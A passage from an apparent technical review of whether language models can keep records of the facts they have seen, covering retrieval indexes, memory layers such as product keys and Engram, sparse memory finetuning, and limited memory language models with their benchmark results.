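A second test used laboratory measurements of wine, in sentences such as "The pH of wine_00001 is 3.210". Measurements of the same property had an average similarity of 0.96. This test also compared two ways of finding a separate record, by its exact key or by embedding search:

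| Facts stored | Separate records, exact key | Separate records, embedding search | Shared memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 100% | 100% | 13.3% |
| 100 | 100% | 87.7% | 2.3% |
| 1,000 | 100% | 57.5% | 0.17% |
| 10,000 | 100% | 28.0% | 0.02% |

Separate storage therefore accounts for only part of the advantage. With 10,000 perfectly preserved records, embedding search still returned the wrong record 72% of the time. The perfect score in the first column is almost guaranteed, because the test supplies the hash map with the exact key.

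The shared memory is also a much weaker comparison than a language model would be. It stores each fact once, by simple addition, whereas a language model adjusts its weights over many examples and can learn to keep facts apart. Zahn and colleagues acknowledge that their argument does not cover facts learned in ordinary training. The result also does not show that networks can't store items separately, since Norman and O'Reilly's hippocampal model is a network that does. The experiments used one small embedding model and mostly artificial facts. All the queries were about stored facts, so the experiments provide no false-alarm rate.

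The hard part of this design is converting ordinary language into the right key. Zahn and colleagues asked three language models to convert ten statements into the standard form, each in a separate request. Claude Sonnet 4.5 used the expected name for the relation 70% of the time, GPT-5.2 60% and GPT-4o mini 50%. If a model files a birthplace under "was_born_in" and a later search uses "birth_place", the lookup will return "not found" for a fact that is in the store. A fixed list of permitted names prevents this, but only for relations the developers anticipated. Zahn and colleagues also searched 16,309 facts from Wikipedia with questions in ordinary language, using embeddings instead of keys. The top result was right 46% of the time for facts in the standard form and 4% for the original sentences.

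A store like this also has to keep old values, even though most users want the current or correct one. If a correction overwrites a misprinted birthday, the system loses the record it needs to answer truthfully whether it has seen the misprint. The design of Zahn and colleagues can keep earlier versions with their dates.

### When the index has nothing to offer

Even with perfect search, the model's weights still hold facts, and a retrieval index seldom contains everything the model trained on. When a search finds nothing, the model can still answer from its weights or by guessing, and its answer looks the same either way.

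*Sufficient Context* (Joren, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) studies what models do when the retrieved text is not sufficient to answer a question. The paper calls text sufficient if it contains enough information for a definite, plausible answer, even if the text is false. "Ali lives in Paris" is not sufficient for the question of which country Ali lives in, because there is also a Paris in Texas.

They hand-labelled 115 difficult questions, each paired with its retrieved text, and found the text sufficient to answer 55% of them. The table shows how often each model was right, declined to answer, or was wrong.

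| Model | Sufficient: right | Declined | Wrong | Insufficient: right | Declined | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 84.1% | 1.6% | 14.3% | 9.6% | 50.0% | 40.4% |
| GPT-4o | 82.5% | 4.8% | 12.7% | 23.1% | 61.5% | 15.4% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 85.7% | 11.1% | 3.2% | 9.6% | 53.8% | 36.5% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 77.8% | 4.8% | 17.5% | 7.7% | 73.1% | 19.2% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 71.4% | 3.2% | 25.4% | 9.6% | 55.8% | 34.6% |

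All five models declined to answer far more often when the text was insufficient, so they did detect this to some extent. But they still answered 15% to 40% of those questions incorrectly. The models are from 2024, and current ones may do better. The sample is also small, with only 52 questions where the text was insufficient.

Retrieval can make a model decline fewer questions. With retrieved text, the share of questions declined fell from 84.1% to 52% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from 100% to 18.6% for Gemini 1.5 Pro, and only from 34.4% to 31.2% for GPT-4o. Some of this drop is welcome, because the models could answer questions that they had been right to decline without the text, such as those about recent events. But Joren and colleagues suspect that the mere presence of related text also makes a model more confident.

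The published results include a full breakdown for Mistral 7B, a small model, on two sets of questions. On Musique, whose questions require combining several facts, retrieval raised the share of correct answers from 6.6% to 28.8%. Most of this gain came from questions the model had declined to answer without retrieval, and wrong answers fell only from 63.6% to 59.4%. On HotpotQA, retrieval cut wrong answers from 60.4% to 44.2%, and the model declined slightly more often.

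A right answer doesn't show that the index contained the fact either. On three larger sets of questions, the leading models were right 35–62% of the time when an automatic judge had rated the text as insufficient. Joren and colleagues think this is mainly because the models had already learned many of the answers in training. Sometimes the question was yes-or-no, so a guess had a fifty-fifty chance of being right, or the text supplied part of the answer and the model's weights supplied the rest.

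Training a model to admit ignorance did not solve the problem. Joren and colleagues trained Mistral on 2,000 questions with retrieved text, and replaced 400 of the answers with "I don't know". In one version, all 400 were for questions that the text was insufficient to answer. On Musique, that model declined 2.2% of new questions and got 74.8% wrong, both worse than before training. The results varied a lot from one stage of training to the next, so a better training method might work.

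A blunter remedy is to block the answer whenever the retrieved text is insufficient, but this would also block correct answers that come from the model's weights. Joren and colleagues instead combined an automatic rating of whether the text was sufficient with the model's own confidence, and had the system decline to answer when the two together predicted an error. Among the questions the system still answered, the share of correct answers rose by 2–10% for Gemini, GPT and Gemma, though Gemma gained nothing on Musique. The combined score predicts whether an answer will be correct, so it can't replace a record of what the model has seen.

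## Can a memory table inside the network answer the question?

An external index does not move facts out of the network's weights, where no search can list them. Some researchers have instead built a lookup table, called a memory layer, into the network and trained the two together. The network uses only a few of the table's entries for each token. If the trained table held little besides facts, looking up a fact there might show whether the network had learned it.

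### Searching a million entries cheaply

Most language models have a block of weights in each layer, the feed-forward network, that processes every token. Lample, Sablayrolles and colleagues (2019), in *Large Memory Layers with Product Keys*, replaced this block with a table in up to three layers. Each entry has a key for searching and a value for the output, and the model learns both in training. For each token, the layer works as follows:

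1. It turns the model's internal state into a query, a list of numbers as long as a key.
2. It scores each key by multiplying its numbers with the matching ones in the query and adding up the results.
3. It selects the entries with the highest scores, usually 32, and converts the scores into weights that add up to 1.
4. It returns the weighted sum of those entries' values.

Scoring a million keys for every token would be slow, so Lample and colleagues build each key from two halves. With 1,024 left halves and 1,024 right halves, there are 1,048,576 possible keys, but the model stores only the 2,048 halves. It splits the query too, finds the 32 best left halves and the 32 best right halves, and considers only their 1,024 combinations. A combination's score is the sum of the scores of its halves.

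This shortcut finds the same entries as a full search. If a key's left half is not among the 32 best, replacing it with any of those 32 gives a key that scores at least as high, so the search can choose those 32 keys instead. For a table of this size, the shortcut takes about a thousandth of the work of a full search.

Lample and colleagues trained their models on 28 billion words of news. A 12-layer model with one memory table reached a perplexity of 15.6, slightly better than the 16.0 of a 24-layer model without one, and ran about twice as fast.

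### How much the table helps with facts

In *Memory Layers at Scale*, Berges, Oğuz and colleagues (2024) enlarged the table to 64 million entries, or 128 billion weights, and shared it across three layers. They compared models on two sets of factual questions. The first score below is the percentage of exact answers, and the second also credits partial word matches.

| Model | Total weights | NaturalQuestions | TriviaQA |
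|---|---|---|---|
| No table | 1.3 billion | 7.8 | 32.6 |
| Mixture of experts | 3.5 billion | 8.1 | 31.5 |
| Table with 1 million entries | 3.4 billion | 13.7 | 42.9 |
| Table with 64 million entries | 139 billion | 20.8 | 62.1 |
| Llama 2 7B, no table | 7 billion | 25.1 | 64.0 |

Training Llama 2 7B took ten times as much computation as training the model with the largest table. A mixture of experts is another way to add weights with little extra computation. It contains many alternative feed-forward networks, called experts, and sends each token through only a few. Extra weights hardly helped on these questions when added as experts but helped a lot when added as a table, so the benefit does not come just from having more weights.

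The table helped less in a larger model. Adding a table of 64 billion weights to a model with 8 billion other weights raised the TriviaQA score from 63.6 to 68.2 and the NaturalQuestions score from 25.2 to 27.1. Tables could replace only some of the feed-forward networks before the model got worse.

These scores measure which facts a model can produce but don't distinguish a wrong answer from an abstention. Berges and colleagues mention fewer hallucinations only as something they hope new training methods will achieve.

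### Engram, a table addressed by words

DeepSeek, a Chinese AI developer, uses a table with a simpler kind of address. Cheng, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Memory via Scalable Lookup*, call it Engram, after the term for the physical trace of a memory in the brain. The model does not learn how to search this table, because the last few tokens of the text determine which rows it reads:

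1. The system merges tokens that differ only in details such as capital letters, so that "Apple" and "apple" count as the same.
2. It takes the last two tokens and the last three tokens as two separate sequences.
3. It runs each sequence through eight hash functions, called heads. Each head has its own table and picks one row from it, so the system reads 16 rows in all.
4. It joins the 16 rows into one long list of numbers, m.
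5. It computes a gate between 0 and 1, multiplies the retrieved information by it, and adds the result to the network's internal state.

The gate lets the context suppress a retrieved vector that doesn't fit. Its formula is

α = σ( norm(h) · norm(W_K m) / √d ),

where h is the internal state, d is how many numbers h contains, and W_K is a learned matrix that turns m into a key of the same length. The function norm rescales a list so that its average squared value is 1, and σ(z) = 1/(1 + exp(−z)) squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. The layer's contribution is α · W_V m, where W_V is another learned matrix, followed by a small adjustment that draws on neighbouring positions.

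In DeepSeek's test models d is 2,560, which makes the gate very sensitive to small changes in the similarity between the state and the key. If we ignore any learned rescaling, a cosine similarity of 0.1 gives a gate of 0.99, a similarity of 0 gives 0.5, and a similarity of −0.1 gives 0.006.

Cheng and colleagues then asked how to divide a fixed number of weights between experts and the table. They moved different shares of the spare weights, meaning those a model doesn't use for a given token, from experts to the table. The best share was 20–25% in both the 5.7-billion-weight and 9.9-billion-weight models. In the larger one, the average next-token penalty fell from 1.7248 to 1.7109, so the model gave the correct token about 1.4% more probability. With about 60% of the spare weights in the table, the models did only as well as with none there. Cheng and colleagues argue that moving more than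 the best share takes away too much of the computation a model needs for reasoning that depends on context.

They also trained two models, each with 26.7 billion weights, on the same 262 billion tokens. One had 72 experts to choose from, and the other had 55 experts and a table with 5.7 billion weights.

| Test | Experts only | Experts and table |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU (exam questions) | 57.4 | 60.4 |
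| TriviaQA (facts) | 48.8 | 50.7 |
| PopQA (facts, many of them obscure) | 19.2 | 19.4 |
| BBH (reasoning) | 50.9 | 55.9 |
| ARC-Challenge (science questions) | 70.1 | 73.8 |
| HumanEval (programming) | 37.8 | 40.8 |
| MATH (mathematics) | 28.3 | 30.7 |

Surprisingly, a lookup table helped more with reasoning than with recalling facts. Cheng and colleagues explain that an ordinary model needs several layers to work out that "Diana, Princess of Wales" is one person. A table can supply this early, which leaves more layers for everything else. Consistent with this, they found that the internal states at layer 5 of the model with a table most resembled those at about layer 12 of the model without one. The table also seems to free the attention mechanism for longer-range connections. After further training on long texts, the model with a table found 97% of the target items in a test that hides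 several in a long document, compared with 84.2% for the model without one.

### Switching the table off

To see what the table contributed, Cheng and colleagues blocked its output without retraining the model. The model kept only 29–44% of its scores on factual tests but 81–93% on reading comprehension, where the answer is in the text provided. They warn that the network was always trained with the table, so running without it may have caused some of the drop in scores through mismatch alone. They therefore draw conclusions only from the two extremes, facts and reading comprehension.

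On TriviaQA, the model scored 50.7 with its table and about 15 with the table removed, while a model trained without a table scored 48.8. This suggests that the table mostly held facts that the experts would otherwise have learned. Training separated facts from the rest of what the model learned to a considerable extent, even though it wasn't explicitly set up to do so.

The separation was incomplete, though, and the network went on writing plausible answers after losing its main store of facts. In *Let the Gate Decide*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) set to zero the tables in DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, which take up 203 GB, or 40% of the model's stored size. Its PopQA score fell by 36.8 points, from 52.4 to about 16. The remaining score must have come from facts in the other weights. The new answers were still well formed, but the facts in them were wrong. The mismatch with training applies here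 too, so a network trained with its tables sometimes empty might respond differently.

### Why a lookup is not a record

A lookup in these tables can't be used to tell whether the model has seen an input before. A product-key layer always finds the 32 best entries, however poor the match, and scales their weights to add up to 1. The scaling discards information about how closely the entries matched, as it does in a nearest-neighbour language model. In Engram, every sequence of tokens has an address, even one that never occurred in training.

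Different sequences also share rows, because a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens allows about 16 billion two-token sequences, far more than a table has rows. Two sequences are very unlikely to share rows in all eight tables, so each sequence's combination of rows is nearly unique, but each row mixes traces of many sequences.

A Bloom filter still works despite collisions because its unused positions stay at 0, but an Engram row has no value that means "nothing recorded here". Marking the rows that training had changed would not help for long, because practically every row would soon be marked. The models in *Think Twice* (2026), for example, had about 1.7 million rows per table and trained on 805 billion tokens.

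In *A Collision-Free Hot-Tier Extension for Engram-Style Conditional Memory*, Lin (2026) gave the 100,000 most frequent two-token sequences and the 100,000 most frequent three-token sequences their own rows. The function that assigns these rows returns an arbitrary row for any sequence not on the list, so Lin stored a fingerprint, a short code computed from the sequence, next to each row and checked it at every lookup. This is a real membership test, but it covers only common phrases, and the model used it only to choose between two tables.

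Removing the collisions didn't help the model predict text. The average penalty was 4.480 with the separate rows and 4.481 without them, a difference much smaller than the variation between training runs. Lin's models were small and trained on only 82 million tokens, so collisions may matter more in larger models trained on more text. *TF-Engram* (2026) argues that collisions do blur what a table stores, and proposes keeping an entry for each phrase on disk. But if a model predicts text just as well with shared rows, developers who care only about prediction have little reason to use separate ones.

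Even without collisions, an Engram table would record phrases rather than facts. In "Anya Briar Forger was born on October 12, 1996", the lookup after "12" depends only on "October 12" and "on October 12", which both appear in many training sentences about other people. Every short sequence in a near miss can therefore have appeared in training even if the whole sentence never did. Product-key layers avoid this limit because their queries come from an internal state that can include the name.

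The entries also have no source, because training adjusts them like any other weights. In *ExplicitLM*, Yu, Zheng and colleagues (2025) built a table of a million readable strings of up to 16 tokens, with links to the documents they came from. A fifth of the entries hold selected facts and stay fixed, while the rest change during training, so only the fixed ones are dependable records. *Fast-weight Product Key Memory* (2026) describes a table that the model writes to as it reads a document. Researchers could trace each retrieved entry back to the tokens the model had stored there. This table is much closer to an episodic store, though the demonstration covered a single document of about 4,000 tokens.

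### Could the gate or the choice of entries reveal exposure?

The gate is a more promising signal than the retrieved vector. If a name never occurred in training, its rows hold only what other sequences left there. That content probably won't fit the context, so the gate should stay nearly closed. Cheng and colleagues published pictures in which the gate opened at the end of familiar names and phrases, such as "Alexander the Great" and "By the way". But each token had eight gates, and they showed the ones that best matched this pattern. They also did not compare names from the training data with names outside it.

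No one seems to have published a test of whether the gate, or the choice of entries, distinguishes seen items from unseen ones. In the closest result, Yu and colleagues found that successful retrieval from their table was 49% more common when the model's prediction was right than when it was wrong. This link between retrieval and correct answers is little evidence of whether an item was in the table.

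Researchers have reported inconsistent findings about gates. Chen and colleagues found that gates open wider for rare sequences. When DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash processed "Who is the author of The Pianoplayers?", one gate was 0.035 at "The" and 0.20–0.26 at the three tokens of "Pianoplayers". The rows for those three tokens came up at most 15 times in a sample of 115 million tokens, while those for "The" came up about half a million times. But the sample wasn't the model's training data, so we can't tell from it how the gate responds to sequences that weren't in that training data.

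In Lin's small models, the gate favoured frequent sequences, even after the models had become worse at predicting text there than elsewhere. The two models in *Think Twice* closed their gates almost completely, to averages between 0.0001 and 0.0031, and removing the table barely affected their performance. *Think Twice* suggests that earlier layers already did what the table was meant to do, and that collisions made the retrieved vectors too noisy to be useful.

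These differences make sense if training opens the gate wherever the retrieved vector helps to predict the next token, which depends on the context as well as on past exposure. For one row that the model reads after "a good", Chen and colleagues found that the sum of the squared gates was 57 times as large in "key to a good holiday" as in "there is a good and clear reason". At best, then, the gate measures a kind of familiarity with a phrase rather than with a statement.

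The choice of rows reveals even less in Engram, because it depends only on the words. The system reads the same rows for a name whether or not the name appeared in training. *MoME* (Li, Sigal and Liao, 2026) gives each token several entries and selects among them by context, so "python" can lead to one entry for the programming language and another for the snake. This improved prediction slightly in small models, but the selection shows which meaning fits, not whether a particular statement appeared in training. In a product-key layer the keys are learned, so the choice of entries could in principle reflect what appeared in training.

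### Writing new facts into the table

A table could still serve as an episodic store if developers wrote facts into it deliberately. Lin, Zettlemoyer and colleagues tried this in *Continual Learning via Sparse Memory Finetuning* (2025), using a product-key layer of a million entries in a model with 1.3 billion weights. They taught the model 1,000 facts from TriviaQA one after another, each in many wordings.

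The difficulty is choosing which entries to change. A single training step can touch up to 100,000 of them, and many also help with grammar or general knowledge. Lin and colleagues borrowed a formula from document search, which scores entry i as

(share of the current reads that go to i) × log( (B + 1) / (b_i + 1) ),

where B is the number of batches of ordinary text in a comparison set and b_i is how many of those batches use entry i. An entry scores highly if the new fact uses it often and ordinary text rarely does. The method updates the values of the 500 highest-scoring entries and leaves everything else unchanged.

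The model learned the new facts at least as well as with the usual methods and forgot much less. Its score on NaturalQuestions fell by 11%, compared with 89% for full finetuning, which updates all the weights, and 71% for LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights. *Improving Sparse Memory Finetuning* (2026) reports a similar advantage after adding memory layers to models trained without them.

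Such a table spreads each fact across many entries rather than storing it as a single record. For each fact, Lin and colleagues identified the entries that the question shared with all the wordings used in training, typically 100–500. A question about the name of the cat in the television series *Rising Damp* had 169, though updating 25 entries was enough for the model to answer correctly. This overlap helps with reworded questions, which a hash lookup can't match. But because the method changes only the values, the same question selects the same entries before and after the model learns the answer. The selected entries therefore can't show whether the fact has been written into the table.

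Li (2026), in *User as Engram*, wrote personal facts, such as the name of a user's doctor, into the rows of small Engram models. The last few words before the answer determine which 16 rows are used. Li adjusted only the numbers in those rows until the model gave the right answer. In a test with 16 facts, the internal states at all other positions in the sentence stayed exactly the same.

Writing a fact into the table also raised the gate's value at the trigger from 0.02 to 0.99, while its value elsewhere stayed at about 0.04. This is the best evidence so far that a gate can indicate whether something is in the table. But Li's procedure changed the rows specifically to produce an answer, and ordinary training may not separate seen and unseen phrases nearly as clearly.

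Li's system also keeps a list of the rows it has changed for each user, so a program could check more directly by computing a phrase's 16 addresses and seeing whether all of them are on the list, much as a Bloom filter checks its bits. Even with 1,000 facts, the changed rows take up less than 1% of the table, so an unrelated phrase would almost never pass, though a related one easily could. For example, "My favourite spice is" and "Her favourite spice is" end in the same three words, so they share all 16 rows. The check would also cover only the trigger, not the answer that followed it.

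Rewording causes the opposite error, because a question with a different ending leads to different rows. Li addressed this by storing each fact under several wordings. On 16 facts with four rewordings each, the model gave the right answer 96.9% of the time, compared with 60–75% for systems that searched stored facts by embedding. But this works only for wordings that someone anticipated. Recall also got worse as facts accumulated, because a user's rows interfered with one another. With 1,000 facts in one user's table, the model's first choice was right only 35% of the time.

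The clearest limit appeared when a question required two stored facts. Li wrote 63 pairs of facts into the largest model, such as "my doctor is Patel" and "Patel works at Globex", then asked questions like "where does my doctor work?". The model recalled individual facts 99.2% of the time. When the question ended in the trigger words of the second fact, it answered correctly 90.6% of the time. When it had to connect the two facts itself, accuracy fell to 12.9%, close to chance. Li attributes the few successes to coincidental word matches.

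Li's remedy was to train one LoRA adapter on other users' facts, so that it learned how to reason from facts without learning the test users' own. The adapter and table together answered an average of 41% of indirect questions, compared with 7% for a separate adapter that had to both hold each user's facts and reason from them. The shared adapter raised the model's prediction loss on unrelated text by about half, while the table rows that held the facts had no measurable effect on it.

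## What happens when a model is trained to keep facts out of its weights?

Li wrote new facts into models that had already learned many others in the usual way. In *Pre-training Large Memory Language Models with Internal and External Knowledge*, Zhao, Zalouk and colleagues (2025) changed pretraining so that it puts little pressure on the weights to memorize facts. Their models, now known as limited memory language models, fetch facts from a database as they generate text. These models are the closest existing test of the proposal to pair an episodic store with a generalizing network.

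### Leaving facts out of the penalty

Zhao and colleagues treat a fact as an entity, a relation and a value, such as "Napoleon", "birth date" and "August 15, 1769". They prepared about 3 billion tokens of Wikipedia text in three steps:

1. GPT-4o marked the facts in a small sample of passages.
2. A smaller model learned from these examples and marked the facts in the whole collection, which produced a database of 54.6 million facts.
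3. Each marked fact got a lookup in front of it, complete with the value that the database would return. The text then reads "Napoleon was born on", followed by the lookup and its result, followed by "August 15, 1769" as in the original sentence.

The training penalty covers every token except the returned values:

L = −Σ log p(x_t | x_<t), summed over all positions t outside M,

where x_t is the token at position t, x_<t is everything before it, and M is the set of positions taken up by returned values and the markers that close them.

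Suppose a model assigns equal probability to each of the 67,200 possible dates for Forger's birth. In ordinary training, it would incur a penalty of about 11.1 on the correct date, and training would adjust the weights to make that date more likely. Here the penalty excludes the date where it first appears, in the lookup result. The penalty includes the date in the sentence that follows, but the model can copy it from a few tokens earlier. So the model learns to look up and copy the date, and gets no direct training to recall it unaided.

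The finished model writes the entity and relation itself, and the system returns the value of the most similar entry. A model with 382 million weights scored 31.9 on FactScore, which is roughly the percentage of claims in generated biographies that a reference source supports. A model of the same size trained on the same text without lookups scored 14.0. Llama 2 7B, which is about 18 times as large, scored 34.0.

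### Using the model's internal state as the query

Many facts don't fit neatly into an entity, a relation and a value, and a lookup can fail because the model words the relation differently from the database. Feldman, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *CO-LMLM*, therefore dropped the written query. In their model, Co-LMLM, a lookup works as follows:

1. The model produces a marker that opens a fact, in the same way as it produces any other token.
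2. The system takes the model's internal state at that marker, from the last layer, and uses it as the query.
3. It finds the most similar key in the index. The value stored with that key is a short piece of text, such as a date or a name.
4. It inserts this text and a closing marker, and the model continues writing, usually by restating the fact.

The model has to learn internal states that find the right entry. For this, each marked fact in the training text comes with a question that the fact answers, such as "When was Anya Briar Forger born?". The same model reads the question and produces a state for it too. A contrastive loss then pulls the state at the fact's marker towards the state for its own question and away from those for other questions:

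ℓ = −log( e^(f·q/τ) / Σ e^(f·q_k/τ) ), with the sum taken over all questions k in the batch.

Here f is the state at the marker, q is the state for the matching question, and f·q is their cosine similarity. The constant τ is 0.07, so small differences in similarity have a large effect. If the right question has a similarity of 0.9 and another has 0.7, the right one gets about 17 times as much weight. Feldman and colleagues average this loss with the reverse loss, which matches questions to facts, and add a quarter of the result to the next-token penalty. As in the earlier design, the next-token penalty excludes the marked facts.

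After training, they run the model over the text once more and store its state at each marker as a key, with the marked words as the value. Wikipedia yields about 240 million entries, and adding a large collection of educational web pages brings the total to 2.2 billion. Someone can read each entry, trace it to its source document, or delete it, which nobody can do with the entries of an ordinary memory layer.

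### Scores with the database on and off

For comparison, Feldman and colleagues trained ordinary models of the same two sizes on the same Wikipedia text. They also tested Co-LMLM without its database by preventing it from producing the marker that starts a lookup.

| Test | 135M: ordinary | 135M: database on | 135M: database off | 360M: ordinary | 360M: database on | 360M: database off |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
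| SimpleQA (hard factual questions) | 0.1 | 18.2 | 1.0 | 0.3 | 21.2 | 0.7 |
| PopQA (rare entities) | 15.2 | 47.3 | 15.4 | 16.2 | 46.5 | 13.5 |
| TriviaQA (general trivia) | 6.4 | 28.4 | 4.7 | 7.5 | 31.4 | 6.0 |
| T-REx (completing factual statements) | 38.2 | 40.5 | 21.7 | 46.3 | 47.4 | 27.4 |
| FactScore (biographies) | 10.4 | 35.0 | 18.0 | 10.0 | 34.2 | 18.7 |

Co-LMLM also better predicted Simple English Wikipedia articles that were not in the training text. Its perplexity was 11.8 against 14.4 for the ordinary model at the smaller size, and 10.5 against 14.0 at the larger. This measure slightly favors Co-LMLM because it ignores how well the model predicts where a lookup should start, but the ranking was the same under a stricter version that includes this.

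On five tests of language understanding, where guessing would average 30.7, the smaller models tied at about 38.5. The larger Co-LMLM averaged 40.6 and its ordinary counterpart 41.8. When both were also trained on web text, they tied at about 55.

The ordinary models had no database, so the table compares systems with very different amounts of memory. The compressed keys for 240 million entries take roughly 58 GB, while the larger model's weights take less than 1 GB. An ordinary model that could search Wikipedia passages closed much of the gap. When both were trained on web text, it beat Co-LMLM on TriviaQA and T-REx but did worse on SimpleQA and PopQA. Much of the improvement therefore comes from access to a large store of information, whether or not the weights also hold facts.

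The web-trained Co-LMLM scored 21.7 on SimpleQA, about the same as GPT-4o mini and higher than Claude Sonnet 4.5. But SimpleQA measures what models can recall from their weights, and Co-LMLM looked the answers up.

### What stays in the weights

With the database off, the larger model still completed 27.4% of the T-REx statements, about three-fifths of the ordinary model's score. Some of these facts may have reached the weights because the annotators missed them, or marked them in one document but not another. A model can complete other statements without remembering the particular fact. For example, the expected completion of "Jaideep Sahni (born 1968) is an Indian" is "actor", which a model might guess from the wording alone.

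With its database off, Co-LMLM did about as well as an ordinary model on PopQA. This is weak evidence about whether its training kept facts out of its weights, because ordinary models this small memorize few facts about rare entities, which left the training little to keep out.

Oddly, Co-LMLM wrote more accurate biographies without its database than the ordinary model did, with FactScores of 18.7 and 10.0. Feldman and colleagues don't explain this. Perhaps a model that cannot mark a fact tends to write vaguer sentences, which are easier to get right. The 382-million-weight model from the earlier study showed no such effect, scoring 12.8 without its database against 14.0 for its ordinary counterpart.

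Invented facts give cleaner evidence, because they can't appear elsewhere in a model's training data. Zhao and colleagues trained models on facts about invented authors and tracked how well the models predicted the values a lookup would return. Under ordinary training, the models soon predicted these values well. When the penalty left the values out, the models predicted them badly throughout training. This is good evidence that the method keeps facts marked by the annotators out of the weights, though the test covered only a small set of facts, all of them marked.

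### Deleting a fact

The invented authors come from TOFU, a benchmark for unlearning (removing the influence of particular training data from a model). It has 20 questions about each of 200 authors. Both teams used the version in which a model must forget 5% of the material, and the benchmark compares its answers with those of a model that was never trained on that 5%.

Both limited memory models passed after the researchers removed the relevant database entries, without further training. A statistical test could not distinguish their answers about the deleted authors from those of the comparison model, and their other answers did not get worse. The rival method, negative preference optimization, trains the weights to make the unwanted answers less likely, but it also damaged the model's knowledge of the authors it was supposed to remember.

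Failing to find a difference does not show that there is none. TOFU is also an easy case for deletion, because the researchers knew exactly which facts to remove and had put them all in the database. A real person's birth date might have hundreds of database entries from different documents, and the model might also have learned it into its weights from a few mentions that the annotators missed.

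Deleting an entry, like overwriting one, makes the store a worse record of the past. A list of deleted entries would let the system answer truthfully, but keeping the list could defeat the purpose of the deletion.

### When the database has no match

In the main description of Co-LMLM, the system fetches the single best match and has no way to report that it found none. In the tests, however, Feldman and colleagues rejected any match with a similarity below 0.7. The model then continued as an ordinary language model, so it could still answer questions about facts missing from the database. They also removed the lookups from the text before scoring it, which hid where each answer came from.

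Zhao and colleagues came closer to a "not found" answer. When their model wrote biographies, a search whose best match scored below 0.6 returned the word "unknown", and the model continued writing from there. But they had not trained it to handle this word and left the problem to future work. On T-REx, their model also fell back on ordinary text prediction.

Both systems therefore come close to computing whether they have seen a fact before, but they make little use of the result. A developer could easily report whether each lookup had succeeded. We don't know how reliable that report would be, because neither team counted false matches on a set of facts known to be absent. The deletion test comes closest, since it asks about facts the researchers have just removed. But a model passes that test by answering as if it had never seen the facts, and a model that never saw them may well make up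 an answer.

A fixed similarity threshold may not work well, because nothing in Co-LMLM's training ties it to the boundary between right and wrong matches. Every fact has a matching question in the training batch, so the model is never trained on a query that has no match. The contrastive loss also depends only on differences between similarities. If every similarity rose by 0.1, the loss would stay the same, but many more matches would pass a threshold of 0.7.

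Feldman and colleagues examined the web-trained model's answers to 100 PopQA questions, of which it got 55 right. Of the 45 errors, 32 followed a lookup that returned the wrong fact, and 12 occurred because the model never looked up the relevant fact. In the remaining case, it found the right fact but failed to use it.

One of the wrong lookups was for the director of a film called *The Photo*. The search returned Philip Tannura, a cinematographer, apparently because of the word "photo". Another was for the author of *Rage*, a title shared by at least five books, and the search returned the author of the wrong one. The researchers could not always tell whether the right fact was in the database. Where it was missing, the search should have found nothing, so the wrong match was a false alarm. The 32 errors are therefore an unknown mixture of false alarms and failures to find an existing record.

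The missed lookups are a separate problem. When asked who wrote the screenplay for *Mary's Ankle*, the model looked up the film's year, genre and director but not its screenwriter. Forcing a lookup before the answer raised scores by up to 9.3 points, with the largest gain for the smaller model on T-REx. Across all 1,399 PopQA questions, forcing a lookup corrected 101 of the web-trained model's answers but made 63 correct ones wrong.

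Even when a lookup returns something, the model's next words may not come from the database. In a biography of the footballer Ko Itakura, the model from the earlier study looked up the year he joined a club. The search returned the club's name, Kawasaki Frontale, instead of a year, and the model then wrote "2013". To verify an answer, a program would have to compare the model's words with the retrieved record.

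The same comparison would let a program reject a slightly wrong date, such as October 12 for Forger's birthday. The program could give Co-LMLM the sentence up to the date, force a lookup, and compare the retrieved date with the claimed one. It would also need to open the source document, because the retrieved date alone does not show whose birthday it is.

### Who decides what counts as a fact?

In both designs, a commercial language model first chooses which facts to mark by following written instructions, and smaller models then imitate its choices across the whole training text. The instructions for Co-LMLM are to mark anything someone might plausibly look up with a search engine, about as densely as links appear in a good encyclopedia article. This includes the date of the Battle of Gettysburg, but not the statement that Paris is the capital of France, because nobody needs to look that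 up.

This is a sensible way to decide what a small model should memorize, but it makes the store a poor record of what the model has seen. If the annotators follow the instructions, a search for the capital of France may find nothing, although the training text states it many times.

The smaller annotators also make mistakes. Feldman and colleagues had Claude Opus 5 check the annotators' work on 25 Wikipedia passages, and examined several of the results themselves. Of the 790 items marked, 89% were real facts that the annotators had not already marked in the same document. The annotators missed 19 of 723 facts. At that rate, an index of 240 million entries would still lack several million facts, which the model could have learned in its weights as usual.

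The earlier design can store only what can be expressed as an entity, a relation and a value. Zhao and colleagues say the field still lacks a systematic way to decide which kinds of knowledge belong in a database. Determining whether a model has seen something before doesn't require that decision, because a complete record would include even the facts the model is free to memorize.

### Separating memorized text within the weights

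Other researchers keep everything in the network but try to confine what it memorizes to known parts of it. Ghosal, Maini and Raghunathan (2025), in *Memorization Sinks*, began by showing why this is hard to do after training. They trained a small model on 20,000 short stories, plus 100 that it saw 128 times each, and then tried to find and remove the neurons (individual units) that stored the repeated stories. This damaged the model's general ability or left much of the memorized text in place. Memorized strings of random tokens were easier to remove. Ordinary stories can be stored in the same neurons that the model uses for language in general, so training doesn't have to separate the two.

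They also tried to force the separation by letting only certain neurons learn from the repeated stories and only the others learn from everything else. The model got worse at predicting new stories. Removing the reserved neurons made it even worse, because the other neurons had adapted to their presence.

Their solution, memorization sinks, is less strict. In each feed-forward block, 70% of the neurons are active for all text. The rest form a pool, and each training sequence always switches on the same selection from it. The shared neurons and this selection both learn from the sequence, but later text keeps overwriting what the shared neurons learn about any one story. The story's selection is active less often, so the memory survives there. Once it is stored, the penalty is low and the shared neurons have little left to learn about the story. They end up storing mostly what many sequences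 have in common.

In models with 360 million and 1.7 billion weights, removing the pool closed at least half of the gap between how well the model predicted repeated stories and how well it predicted new ones. Predictions of new text did not get worse. The separation is far from complete, and it depends on recognizing each repetition of a sequence. It still worked when 10% of the labels were wrong, but much less well when half were wrong.

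In *Natively Unlearnable Large Language Models*, Ghosal, Maini and Raghunathan (2026) extended this to about 6 million Wikipedia articles. In a model with a billion weights, each block has 500 shared neurons and a pool of 8,000. An article's title determines which 100 neurons from the pool are active when the model trains on that article. To make the model forget an article, they switch from its 100 neurons to those of the most similar article and leave the weights unchanged.

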